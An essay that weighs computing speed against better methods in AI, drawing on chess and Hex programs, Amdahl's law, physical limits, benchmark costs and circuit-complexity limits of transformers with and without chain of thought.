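According to McCarthy, the psychologist Arthur Jensen suggested, as a guide to research, that all normal humans have the same intellectual mechanisms and that differences in intelligence come from "quantitative biochemical and physiological conditions". McCarthy took these to be speed, short-term memory and the ability to form accurate, retrievable long-term memories. If Jensen was right, an ordinary person with a faster brain and a better memory would be brilliant. His hypothesis covers only normal humans, not other animals such as dogs.

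McCarthy thought the situation in AI was the reverse, since programs lacked mechanisms rather than speed. They could therefore have some abilities that children develop as teenagers while lacking others that two-year-olds have.

Deutsch attributes most differences between people to what they have learned and what they want to learn. Patel objected that the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families correlate at 0.8, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Deutsch replied that some unnoticed trait the twins share might lead both sets of parents to treat them alike. Even if Patel is right that the differences are largely inherited, this wouldn't confirm Jensen's hypothesis, because genes could affect mental mechanisms as well as speed.

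The philosopher Colin McGinn holds that minds differ in kind. He calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to grasp that property. Monkeys may grasp ideas that rats cannot, and people may grasp ideas that monkeys cannot. Vlerick and Boudry (2017) count Noam Chomsky, Jerry Fodor and Thomas Nagel among those who believe that some truths will always be beyond human minds. The usual reason given is that brains evolved to solve immediate practical problems rather than to uncover the fundamental nature of the universe. Running a mind faster would not let it grasp a property it is closed to, because it would only form the same concepts sooner.

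McGinn's claim is hard to test because nobody can give an example of an idea that no human can grasp. Arias Domínguez (2019), in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta*, notes that McGinn himself presents it as an intuition, not an argument, and objects that it fits poorly with intellectual history. People didn't evolve to understand quantum theory, but some do. A machine might one day produce a theory that works but experts can't follow even after decades of study. The 2016 computer proof about colouring whole numbers red and blue is not such a case, because its length alone, about 200 terabytes, explains why nobody has read it.

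### Waiting on the world

If everything sped up equally, nothing would change, as Anders Sandberg (2018) points out. A mind is fast only relative to the things around it, and most of those would not speed up with it. Some bacteria take twenty minutes to divide, which would seem like 139 days to a mind running 10,000 times faster than normal. Finding out how many patients survive for five years after a treatment would still take five years, however fast the mind ran.

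Physical work can also take up more of a researcher's time as a field advances. In the reading group's discussion of Bostrom, one participant described experiments on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. For the first paper, researchers put graphene on a support, attached a few wires and took measurements at low temperature. In later experiments, they had to stack graphene and boron nitride with wires in exact positions, then destroy the support while keeping every surface smooth. Thinking faster would help researchers design such an experiment but not build it.

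Another constraint affects machines that get their speed from many processors working side by side, as most new computers have since about 2005. Extra processors don't help when each step needs the result of the previous one. In 1999 the cryptographer Ron Rivest published a puzzle that takes about 80 trillion squarings, each of which starts from the last result. He expected it to take 35 years. Bernard Fabrot solved it in 2019, after about three and a half years of computing on an ordinary processor. He could have done the squarings sooner with a faster processor, but not by adding more processors of the same speed.

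### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that the part of a job that can't be sped up limits how much faster the whole job can get. If a fraction p of the time is spent on work that becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes 1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s) times faster. Amdahl was writing about dividing a program among several processors, but the formula applies to any job in which only part of the work gets faster.

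Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which 60 go on thinking and 40 on waiting for experiments. Here p is 0.6.

| Speed of thinking | Time thinking | Time waiting | Total | Overall gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 60 days | 40 days | 100 days | None |
| 10 times | 6 days | 40 days | 46 days | 2.2 times |
| 1,000 times | 86 minutes | 40 days | 40.1 days | 2.5 times |
| 1,000,000 times | 5 seconds | 40 days | 40 days | 2.5 times |

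Most of the gain comes from the first tenfold speedup, and no increase in thinking speed can make the project more than 2.5 times faster. This assumes the experiments stay the same. A fast thinker might find a way to do fewer of them, run several at once or replace some with calculations. If that reduced the waiting to four days, the project could become up to 25 times faster.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a similar bottleneck in software development. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. Adopting all the kinds of tool together raised the number of commits (bundles of related code changes) by 180 per cent, but projects by only 50 per cent and releases by 30 per cent. Agents that write and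 edit code alongside the developer increased lines of code by 741 per cent but releases by only 20 per cent.

The researchers attribute the difference to later stages, such as reviewing changes and launching apps, where people still do much of the work. They estimate that extra code is a poor substitute for this work. In their model, even unlimited code would increase output by only a finite amount, as in Amdahl's law. They also found that more new apps were reaching the main app stores, but that total use of new apps had not increased.

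These were not controlled experiments, because developers chose when to adopt the tools. They may have done so when they were about to be busy anyway, although the researchers took several steps to rule this out. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, adds that the researchers calculated no effect on releases for agents that work alone, because those agents can't release software themselves. The bottleneck may therefore shrink if AI systems take over more of the later stages. The findings show how a slow stage limits output, but not what a faster mind would achieve, because an AI tool isn't a human programmer running faster.

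### How much a brain computes

Calculating how fast a machine could run a human mind requires knowing how much computation a brain does, and estimates vary enormously. Vinge described a 1992 workshop where a minority thought that the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's computing power. Another minority thought that single neurons might do far more computation than generally believed, in which case computers could be short by a factor of ten billion.

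In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith, then at the research and grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, published a detailed review of how much computation it would take to match the human brain. One of his methods multiplies the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between nerve cells, by how often signals cross them and by the computation each signal might require. This gives between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations a second. Carlsmith thought 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain at its tasks, given the right program.

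McCarthy's claim that the computers of the 1970s were fast enough looks very bold given this figure. The Cray-1 supercomputer of 1976 could do about 1.6 × 10⁸ operations a second, so for McCarthy to be right, a good program would have to do the brain's work with a few million times less computation than Carlsmith's estimate. This is possible, because evolution may have found an inefficient method, but nobody has written such a program.

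### Physical ceilings

The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Raye, in *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, calls this limit severe, and predicts that even the best possible hardware would melt if it ran too fast. But the limit would still allow a human mind to run much faster. Running Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ operations per second a million times faster takes 10²¹ operations per second. If each one erased 100 bits, the minimum power would be about 300 watts, less than many desktop computers use. In principle, a computer that never erased anything could use even less.

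Existing hardware is far less efficient. Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip does about 10¹⁵ simple operations a second and uses up to 700 watts. A million of them would need up to 700 megawatts, roughly the output of a large power station.

The ultimate limit is much higher still. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that one kilogram of matter can perform at most about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ elementary operations a second. He used a theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin, which implies that a system with energy E can change from one distinct state to another at most 4E/h times a second, where h is Planck's constant. For E, Lloyd used all the energy in the kilogram's mass, given by E = mc². A computer running at this limit in a volume of one litre would be hundreds of millions of degrees hot. The limit is more than 10³⁵ times Carlsmith's estimate for the brain, although an elementary operation is much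 simpler than the operations he counted.

The speed of light is a tighter constraint. *Superintelligence 5* estimates that signals travel about two million times as fast between electronic components as between neurons. A machine with the size and wiring of a brain could therefore run the same mind up to roughly two million times faster. Going beyond this would require shorter connections.

Distance would also isolate a fast mind. Light takes about 37 thousandths of a second to travel from London to New York and back, which would seem like more than ten hours to a mind running a million times faster. A reader's comment on *Subjective relativity time dilation and divergence* describes a similar effect in electronic markets, where trading machines cannot usefully communicate with equally fast machines more than a few kilometres away because the market changes before the information arrives.

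The million H100 chips would have this problem inside a single mind. They would fill a site several hundred metres across, and light takes a millionth of a second to travel 300 metres. To a mind running a million times faster than normal, that delay would seem like a second, so any thought that needed many exchanges across the site would be much slower than the chips. If Carlsmith's estimate is right and each chip had enough memory, the same hardware could run a million separate minds at normal speed far more easily, because separate minds need to exchange much less information.

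## How far search and better methods replace each other

Besides running a program faster, programmers can change the program itself, and they often have to choose between making it compute more and giving it better methods. Chess has the longest record of this choice. McCarthy complained that chess programs substitute "large amounts of computation for understanding". He blamed competition and commerce, and compared the situation to geneticists breeding fruit flies to win races instead of using them to study inheritance. He expected programs to match people with far less computation once researchers better understood how people play.

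### Deep Blue

A traditional chess program tries each of its possible moves, each reply, each answer to that reply, and so on to some depth. It then scores the resulting positions with an evaluation function, a formula based on features such as the pieces left and the safety of the king. It works backwards from these scores, assuming that each side always picks its best move.

The work of searching chess moves grows exponentially with depth. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so there are 30¹², or about 5 × 10¹⁷, sequences of twelve moves (six by each side). In *Deep Blue*, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) describe the IBM machine they built, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In its longer searches during the match, it examined an average of 126 million positions a second. At that rate, searching every twelve-move sequence would take more than 130 years, yet Deep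 Blue reached about that depth in three minutes.

It could do this because it used a method called alpha-beta pruning. If the program has found that one move leaves it level, and then finds that the opponent can answer another move by winning its queen, it can reject the second move without examining any other replies. If it always examined the best moves first, it would need to check only about 2 × 30⁶ sequences, or 1.5 billion, which would take 12 seconds. Without pruning, it could have searched only about seven moves deep in three minutes, so even the standard example of brute force owed much of its depth to a clever method.

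IBM's *Deep Blue* credits "brute force computing power" and gives a speed of 200 million positions a second, which the machine's designers say was typical of quiet positions. Kasparov had beaten an earlier version 4–2 in 1996. For the rematch, the designers more than doubled the number of chess chips, to 480. But having already decided that the machine searched well enough, they spent most of the time between the matches on the evaluation function, which grew from about 6,400 features to more than 8,000. Some of the new features corrected specific weaknesses from the 1996 games. Deep Blue won the rematch 3½–2½, but because its speed and its evaluation had both improved, we can't tell from the result how much each contributed.

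### Fewer positions, more arithmetic

AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind, learned its evaluation instead of getting it from experts. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, describes a neural network that takes a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. A search then follows the lines that look most promising. AlphaZero started with random play and played against itself. After each game, training adjusted the network to predict the result and the moves that the search had preferred. A better network made the search stronger, which gave the network better moves to learn from.

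In 1,000 games against Stockfish, the leading conventional program, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. AlphaZero still won when it had a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, and so examined about one ten-thousandth as many positions. Stockfish came out ahead when AlphaZero had a thirtieth of its time, according to chess24. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) estimates that a human grandmaster examines only hundreds of positions before a move, compared with tens of thousands for AlphaZero and tens of millions for conventional programs.

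This looks like what McCarthy predicted, but AlphaZero did far more work on each position. Its network had 27.6 million parameters and applied most of them at each of the 64 squares, so one position took more than a billion multiplications. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores at about three billion cycles a second each, which left about 2,000 cycles for each position. Even if each cycle did several operations, AlphaZero did over a hundred times more arithmetic in total, though it ran on specialised chips that Stockfish could not use.

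AlphaZero's training also used 5,000 of those chips for about nine hours just to generate practice games. Generating the same games on the four chips it used in the match would have taken about 15 months.

### Chess without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a network could play chess with no search at all. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish evaluate every legal move in each position, spending a twentieth of a second on each move. They then trained a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, to predict the resulting 15.3 billion scores. The network plays the legal move with the highest predicted score.

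Their largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It could not have done this by memorising positions, because almost every game soon reaches a position that nobody has played before. Against other programs, its rating was only 2299. The researchers also ran a tournament to compare other networks with and without search. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91 per cent.

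| Player | Search during play | Tournament rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaZero's value network | None beyond comparing the legal moves | 1992 |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero's value network | None beyond comparing the legal moves | 2418 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 400 simulations | 2858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | None beyond comparing the legal moves | 2299 |
| Stockfish 16 | A twentieth of a second for each legal move | 2711 |

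Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. In both cases, adding a modest search to the same network gained more than 400 points. The new network stayed 400 points below the program it had learned to imitate, and Ruoss and colleagues could not fully close this gap by making the network larger.

The network still relied on search indirectly, because it was trained on scores from Stockfish's searches. Producing those scores on a single processor would have taken 8,864 days, or about 24 years. Training condensed them into parameters that the network can reuse in new positions.

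Later networks do better. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies a Leela network called BT4 and describes its play without search as grandmaster level. However, the paper's own match was a 5–0 win against one player rated above 2100, which is well below grandmaster level. The strongest programs still search. Stockfish was rated 3652 and Leela 3444 in April 2026, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026). Stockfish has used a neural network to evaluate positions since version 12. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) gives a comparison in which this reduced its speed from about 7.5 million positions a second to 4.6 million. Its developers accepted the slower search because the new evaluations were better.

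### An exchange rate in Hex

Chess programs differ in too many ways to show exactly how much search a given amount of training replaces. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this in Hex, where each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with a chain of pieces. He trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, and saved copies at different stages of training. He then had the 9×9 copies examine between 1 and 512 positions before each move.

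A player with ten times as much training could reach the same playing strength with about one-fifteenth of the search. If a player needed to examine 150 positions to reach some level, one with ten times the training needed only about 10. This trade-off held until the player examined only a single position.

Jones was surprised, because he had expected play to need much less computation than training. He explained that a search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to prepare the network for every position it might face. But training happens only once. Suppose it takes a million units of computation and each move then takes 15. Training ten times as much uses 10 million units and reduces each move to 1. This saves 14 units per move, which makes up for the extra 9 million after about 640,000 moves. Heavy training therefore makes sense for a program that many people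 use, and heavy search for a question that someone asks only once.

Larger searches helped each copy a great deal at first, then less and less. Trading search for training doesn't avoid exponential growth as boards get larger. The least training that achieved perfect play grew about sevenfold each time the board gained a row and a column. That training took under three hours on one graphics card for a 9×9 board, and would take nearly 100,000 years for a 19×19 board if the trend continued.

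Jones also found that a player with twice its opponent's computation won about two-thirds of the time. Twice the computation would also give a two-thirds chance of winning a game in which each player draws one random number per unit of computation and the highest number wins. Hex players may similarly be choosing the best strategy from a pool that grows with computation, though Jones thought the match might be a coincidence.

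### More attempts at the same problem

A language model can also use more inference compute, the computation it does while answering, without any change to its parameters. The model can write a longer chain of thought, which is the intermediate text before its answer, or a programmer can run it many times and keep any answer that passes a check.

How much repetition helps depends on the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. When p is one in three, three attempts give about a 70 per cent chance. When p is one in a thousand, about 700 attempts give an even chance. When p is zero, more attempts don't help, as when a program looks for a positive answer only among negative numbers.

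In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tested language models on 68 unsolved problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Thomas Bloom, who keeps the main catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose the problems for their interest and difficulty. A model had to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, so that a program could check the result. The research organisation Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

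OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, for $218 and $247. The other four models solved none. Because of a pricing error, Astra's failed attempts ran past the intended budget and cost between $545 and $572. The larger budget produced one more solution, at $405, which Epoch AI left out of the official score.

Epoch AI also reran Astra with larger budgets and changes to the setup. Across all the attempts, Astra solved five of the problems.

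| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 dates from 1931 and concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different total. The powers of two, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, have this property. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of n numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that no fixed fraction works for every set.

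The attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. The official run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 for each problem solved. Adamczewski and Bloom conclude that spending more finds more solutions, which is true for problems 548 and 571, where a single attempt would probably have failed. But they also report that all 172 attempts at 56 other problems failed. If the attempts were independent, the average success rate on those problems was probably below 2 per cent. The researchers did not vary the budget systematically, so nobody can calculate from these results what ten times as much money would achieve.

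Some of the cost comes from gaps in Lean's library. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the written proof for the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages, while the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the Lean version had to include a proof of a deep result that the library lacked. If mathematicians added such results to the library, the same budget would go further.

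Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October 2026, counting solutions from any source. Many of these solutions were among the more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. OpenAI's proofs were not produced under Epoch AI's fixed budget, so the results can't show how much of OpenAI's success came from a better model and how much from more computation.

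### The same model with a better memory

A harness is the software around a model that manages its memory, tools and repeated attempts. Changing it can affect results more than longer reasoning does. The clearest example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games in which the player has to work out the goal and how to reach it without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next, and condenses the record when it gets too long.

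ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort with each harness. (Costs are to the nearest thousand dollars.)

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
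| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

More reasoning effort generally raised the score with the Standard harness but made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter, where the model solved nearly everything at every setting. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points more with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The adapter was also cheaper at every effort level. On games that both harnesses solved at the same effort level, it used 49 per cent fewer tokens overall.

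An earlier experiment suggests why. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that ARC Prize's harness had been deleting the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, after every move, and removing the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again at each step. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later found a similar effect.

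The adapter contains no hints about the games, so the ability to solve them comes from the model. A good harness also can't make up for a weaker model, since Sol remained far below Astra even with both changes, although on a different set of games. ARC Prize still uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies because it treats them all alike.

In another setup, Astra could run code and wrote its own search programs. For a maze game with guards, it started with a route-finding program, then added others to handle fights and predict the patrols. The model designed the search, and ordinary software carried it out.

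ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that systems' scores typically level off as thinking time increases. McCarthy would probably also have pointed to the expense. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses, and estimates that the electricity to power a brain during one attempt would cost less than a tenth of a cent.

### Better training methods

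Better methods can also reduce the computation needed for training. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that training an image-recognition network to match AlexNet, the leading system of 2012, took 44 times less computation by 2019. The requirement had halved about every 16 months. Over the same period, cheaper hardware would have reduced the cost by a factor of only about 11.

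Estimates for language models are higher and less certain. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues used results published between 2012 and 2023 to estimate that the computation needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, which means it fell by a factor of 2.8 each year. Their 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5 to 14 months, or from a factor of 5.3 to a factor of 1.8 each year. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed that the current factor was about four.

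These figures measure different things. Recognising pictures as well as AlexNet is a fixed and fairly easy target, whereas the language estimate combines models of very different sizes. Researchers also disagree about whether to count better training data as a better method. They seldom retrain old designs at modern scale, so they use a statistical model to estimate how those designs would have performed.

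Earlier work implied that methods had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace this gain directly. By retraining small models with individual improvements removed, they could account for a factor of less than 10. Adding other improvements from the literature brought the total to less than 100.

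Gundlach and colleagues explained much of the difference by the change from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time, to transformers. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computation. In an invented example, a new design does with C units of computation what the old one does with C¹·². The gain is then C⁰·², which is 10 when C is 100,000 and 10,000 when C is 10²⁰, so researchers with large computers would value the new design far more than those with small ones. When Gundlach and colleagues allowed for effects of this kind, they could account for a factor of 6,930, most of it from the transformer.

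There may be no single yearly rate of improvement, because the rate depends on the size of the model. This also complicates McCarthy's view that programmers needed mechanisms more than speed. Some mechanisms show most of their value only on fast machines, and someone working on a slow machine might reasonably have abandoned them.

### The Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), argued instead from the history of AI that general methods that use more and more computation have beaten methods that build in human knowledge. He named two such general methods, search and learning, and gave examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

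According to Sutton, researchers often build their own understanding of a subject into a program, which helps at first and is satisfying. Progress then slows, and eventually someone overtakes them with a simpler method and more computation. He attributed this to the falling cost of computing, which researchers tend to ignore because they plan for the computers they have. He recommended that they build programs that can make discoveries rather than build in what people have already discovered.

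AlphaZero's results support his view. Its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, used the fact that a Go position keeps its meaning when the board is rotated or reflected to get eight training positions from each one. Silver and colleagues left this knowledge out of AlphaZero, yet it won 61 per cent of its games against AlphaGo Zero after the same number of training steps. McCarthy had also used Go as an example of programs lacking understanding. He thought they played it badly because they couldn't divide a position into parts and analyse each separately, as people do, but programs later beat the best players without anyone having to program that ability.

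The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days, in *A Better Lesson* (2019), that successful learning systems contain much human design. His main example was the convolutional network, which applies the same small pattern detector to every part of an image. Its designers built in the knowledge that a cat is still a cat wherever it appears in the picture. Brooks also objected that learning systems need far more examples than people do, and that the cost of computing could not keep falling as it had.

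AlphaZero's network is convolutional too. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that this design suits Go, where the rules are much the same all over the board, better than chess, where a pawn, for example, can move two squares only from its starting row. The network learned chess anyway. Brooks is therefore right that general methods are designs, but this design did not have to fit the game closely.

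The research on training efficiency suggests a way to combine the two views. People invented the transformer, and its main advantage over earlier designs was that it made better use of extra computation. It also has very little knowledge about language built into it. Sutton's examples are evidence against designs that encode what experts know about one subject, but they are compatible with better general designs being worth looking for.

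They don't refute McCarthy either. He claimed that an efficient program for intelligence exists, whereas Sutton gave advice on how to make progress. A huge search might be the quickest way to find a program that itself needs very little computation.

### Modern programs on old computers

Old computers offer a direct test of McCarthy's claim that machines were already fast enough. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999), by Deep Blue's chip designer, suggested that a redesigned chip searching 30 million positions a second might let a desktop computer beat the world champion. Better software turned out to need much less speed. In 2009 the program Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with 9½ points out of 10. Its results corresponded to a rating of about 2900, and it examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, less than one six-thousandth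 of Deep Blue's average.

In 2020 hippke, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, estimated that Stockfish could match Deep Blue on a home computer from 1994. He also found that chess programs with neural networks lose more strength on slow hardware than conventional ones do. McCarthy therefore seems to have been right about chess on the computers of the 1990s, though he was speaking of machines from about 1977. But Stockfish's developers had improved it by testing small changes in millions of games on volunteers' modern computers. Programmers in 1994 would have found the program very hard to produce, even though they could have run it.

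The results for language are much weaker. In December 2024 the company EXO Labs ran language models on a Windows 98 computer with a 350-megahertz Pentium II processor and 128 megabytes of memory. A model with 260,000 parameters produced 39 tokens a second, and a model with 15 million produced about one token a second. Both can do little besides write simple children's stories. Llama 3.2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters that can answer general questions, took nearly two minutes per token, so an answer of a hundred tokens would take about three hours.

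The Pentium was about as fast at arithmetic as the Cray-1 supercomputer of 1976. The Cray-1 had at most about 8 megabytes of memory, enough for the smallest of these models but not for the other two. A computer of the period McCarthy had in mind could therefore have generated short, clumsy stories if anyone had known the right values for the smallest model's 260,000 parameters.

Finding those numbers took modern machines. Andrej Karpathy trained the two story models on stories written by much larger language models. For the 15-million-parameter model, he used four Nvidia A100 chips for a few hours. Even if the chips ran at a third of their top speed for three hours, the Pentium, at one operation per clock cycle, would have needed about 400 years for the same work.

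## Limits set by the design of language models

A computer can run any program that fits in its memory, but a language model is one particular program. Its design may restrict what it can compute, however fast the computer is.

The transformers behind current language models divide text into tokens and represent each token as a list of numbers, which passes through a series of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each list, and a small network then adjusts each list separately. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next token.

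Each layer of a language model works on all the positions in the text at once, but it needs the results of the layer before it. A model with 32 layers therefore does 32 rounds of work in sequence for each token it produces. A longer text or a wider network adds work to each round, and a faster chip finishes each round sooner, but the number of rounds depends only on the number of layers, which the designers fix before training.

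### Shallow circuits

Computer scientists study this kind of limit with circuits of logic gates. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates in the longest chain from an input to the output. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least some fixed number of its inputs are 1, so a single gate can determine whether a motion has at least 501 votes out of 1,000. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve when the number of gates grows polynomially with the length of the input and the depth stays constant.

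*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proved that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems solvable by threshold circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size. Each layer adds, multiplies and divides many short numbers, and such circuits can do this for any number of tokens. Stacking a fixed number of layers gives another circuit of fixed depth. The theorem assumes that the numbers inside the transformer have at most a constant times log n binary digits for a text of n tokens.

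They suggested that any design as easy to run in parallel as the transformer will have a similar limit. This would be awkward for developers, because parallel computation makes it practical to train on huge amounts of text.

### Tracking a series of swaps

If objects A, B, C, D and E start in places 1 to 5 and go through a series of swaps, keeping track of where each one is is a simple task that probably lies outside TC⁰.

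| Instruction | Order afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| Swap places 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| Swap places 3 and 5 | C B E D A |
| Swap places 4 and 2 | C D E B A |

E has moved from place 5 to place 3. Following the list in order takes one step per swap, but many workers together could finish in fewer rounds. One worker combines swaps 1 and 2 into a single rearrangement while another combines swaps 3 and 4, and so on. In the next round they combine the results in pairs. A thousand swaps take ten rounds, and each doubling of the list adds one more. The difficulty is to finish in a fixed number of rounds, however long the list is.

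Tracking a light switch is easier than tracking swaps. Whether the switch is on after a thousand instructions, some of which are "flip", depends only on its starting position and whether the number of flips is odd. The order of the flips doesn't matter, as it does with swaps, and threshold circuits of fixed depth can count them.

David Barrington proved in the 1980s that tracking five objects through a list of swaps is as hard as any problem in NC¹, the class that circuits of two-input gates can solve with depth proportional to log n. If a transformer could do this for every list without writing anything down, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class. Most researchers believe they differ, but this is unproved. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, note that nobody has proved that even one polynomial-time problem lies outside TC⁰. After the refutation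 of the exponential time hypothesis, it would be unwise to treat the separation of TC⁰ and NC¹ as certain.

Merrill and colleagues found the same structure in less artificial tasks, which involved programs that exchange the values of variables, stories about people trading coins, and chess games recorded only by the starting and finishing square of each move. They also proved that state-space models, an alternative design that updates a running summary as it reads, have the same limit in their usual forms. In their experiments, neither kind of network learned to track the rearrangements with a fixed number of layers, but an older recurrent network, which reads one item at a time, needed only one layer.

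### How far a fixed depth reaches

These results are about inputs of unlimited length, so they do not show how well a real model does on a list of a hundred swaps. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, calculated that 32 layers are enough for tasks of this kind on inputs of up to 107 symbols, and 80 layers for up to about 440,000. By these figures, each doubling of the length requires about four more layers.

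The calculation shows that suitable parameters exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. When the researchers trained networks on such tasks, however, the depth needed for success closely matched the theory. A large model therefore probably has enough depth to follow a list that a person could read in an afternoon.

People have a similar limit. In the 1980s the computer scientist Jerome Feldman pointed out that neurons take a few thousandths of a second to respond, while people recognise a picture in about half a second. The brain can therefore do only about a hundred steps in sequence before it recognises the picture. Nobody can track a thousand swaps at a glance either, and people would write down the order as they went.

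### Writing as extra computation

A language model can do the same with a chain of thought. Every token it writes becomes part of its input, so the next pass starts again at the first layer with that result available. A model with 32 layers that writes a thousand tokens has done 32,000 rounds in sequence. To track the swaps, it only has to write the new order after each one.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what different amounts of writing make possible.

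| Tokens written before answering an input of length n | What transformers can compute |
| --- | --- |
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| A multiple of log n | At most, problems that need working memory proportional to log n |
| A multiple of n | At least, every task that a machine with a fixed memory can do in one reading, including the swaps |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

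The proofs that a transformer can compute more by writing show how it can carry out one step of a Turing machine for each token it writes. They assume ideal parameters, an idealised form of attention and a slightly altered way of rescaling the numbers between layers. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves a related result for numbers with a fixed number of digits, as in real hardware. For each gate of a circuit, its transformer looks up the gate's two inputs, computes the output and writes it as one token. However, the construction allows a different transformer for every input length.

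Li and colleagues also trained small transformers to combine rearrangements of five objects. Without a chain of thought, accuracy was mostly about 20 per cent, the same as guessing. In a control experiment, the network was trained on the same intermediate answers but could not read them back before answering. It still did poorly, so the benefit of a chain of thought did not come only from the extra information in training.

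*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that if a transformer may write at least n tokens, where n is the input length, raising that budget to any power above 1 lets it solve new problems. The proof does not assume any unproved separation between complexity classes. For example, some problems cannot be solved with any constant multiple of n tokens but can be solved with a constant multiple of n¹·⁰¹. Earlier simulations of transformers by Turing machines, and the reverse, could show only that a budget of t⁹ is better than one of t. The paper closes most of that gap by adding blank symbols to the inputs, which changes how the budget compares with the input length.

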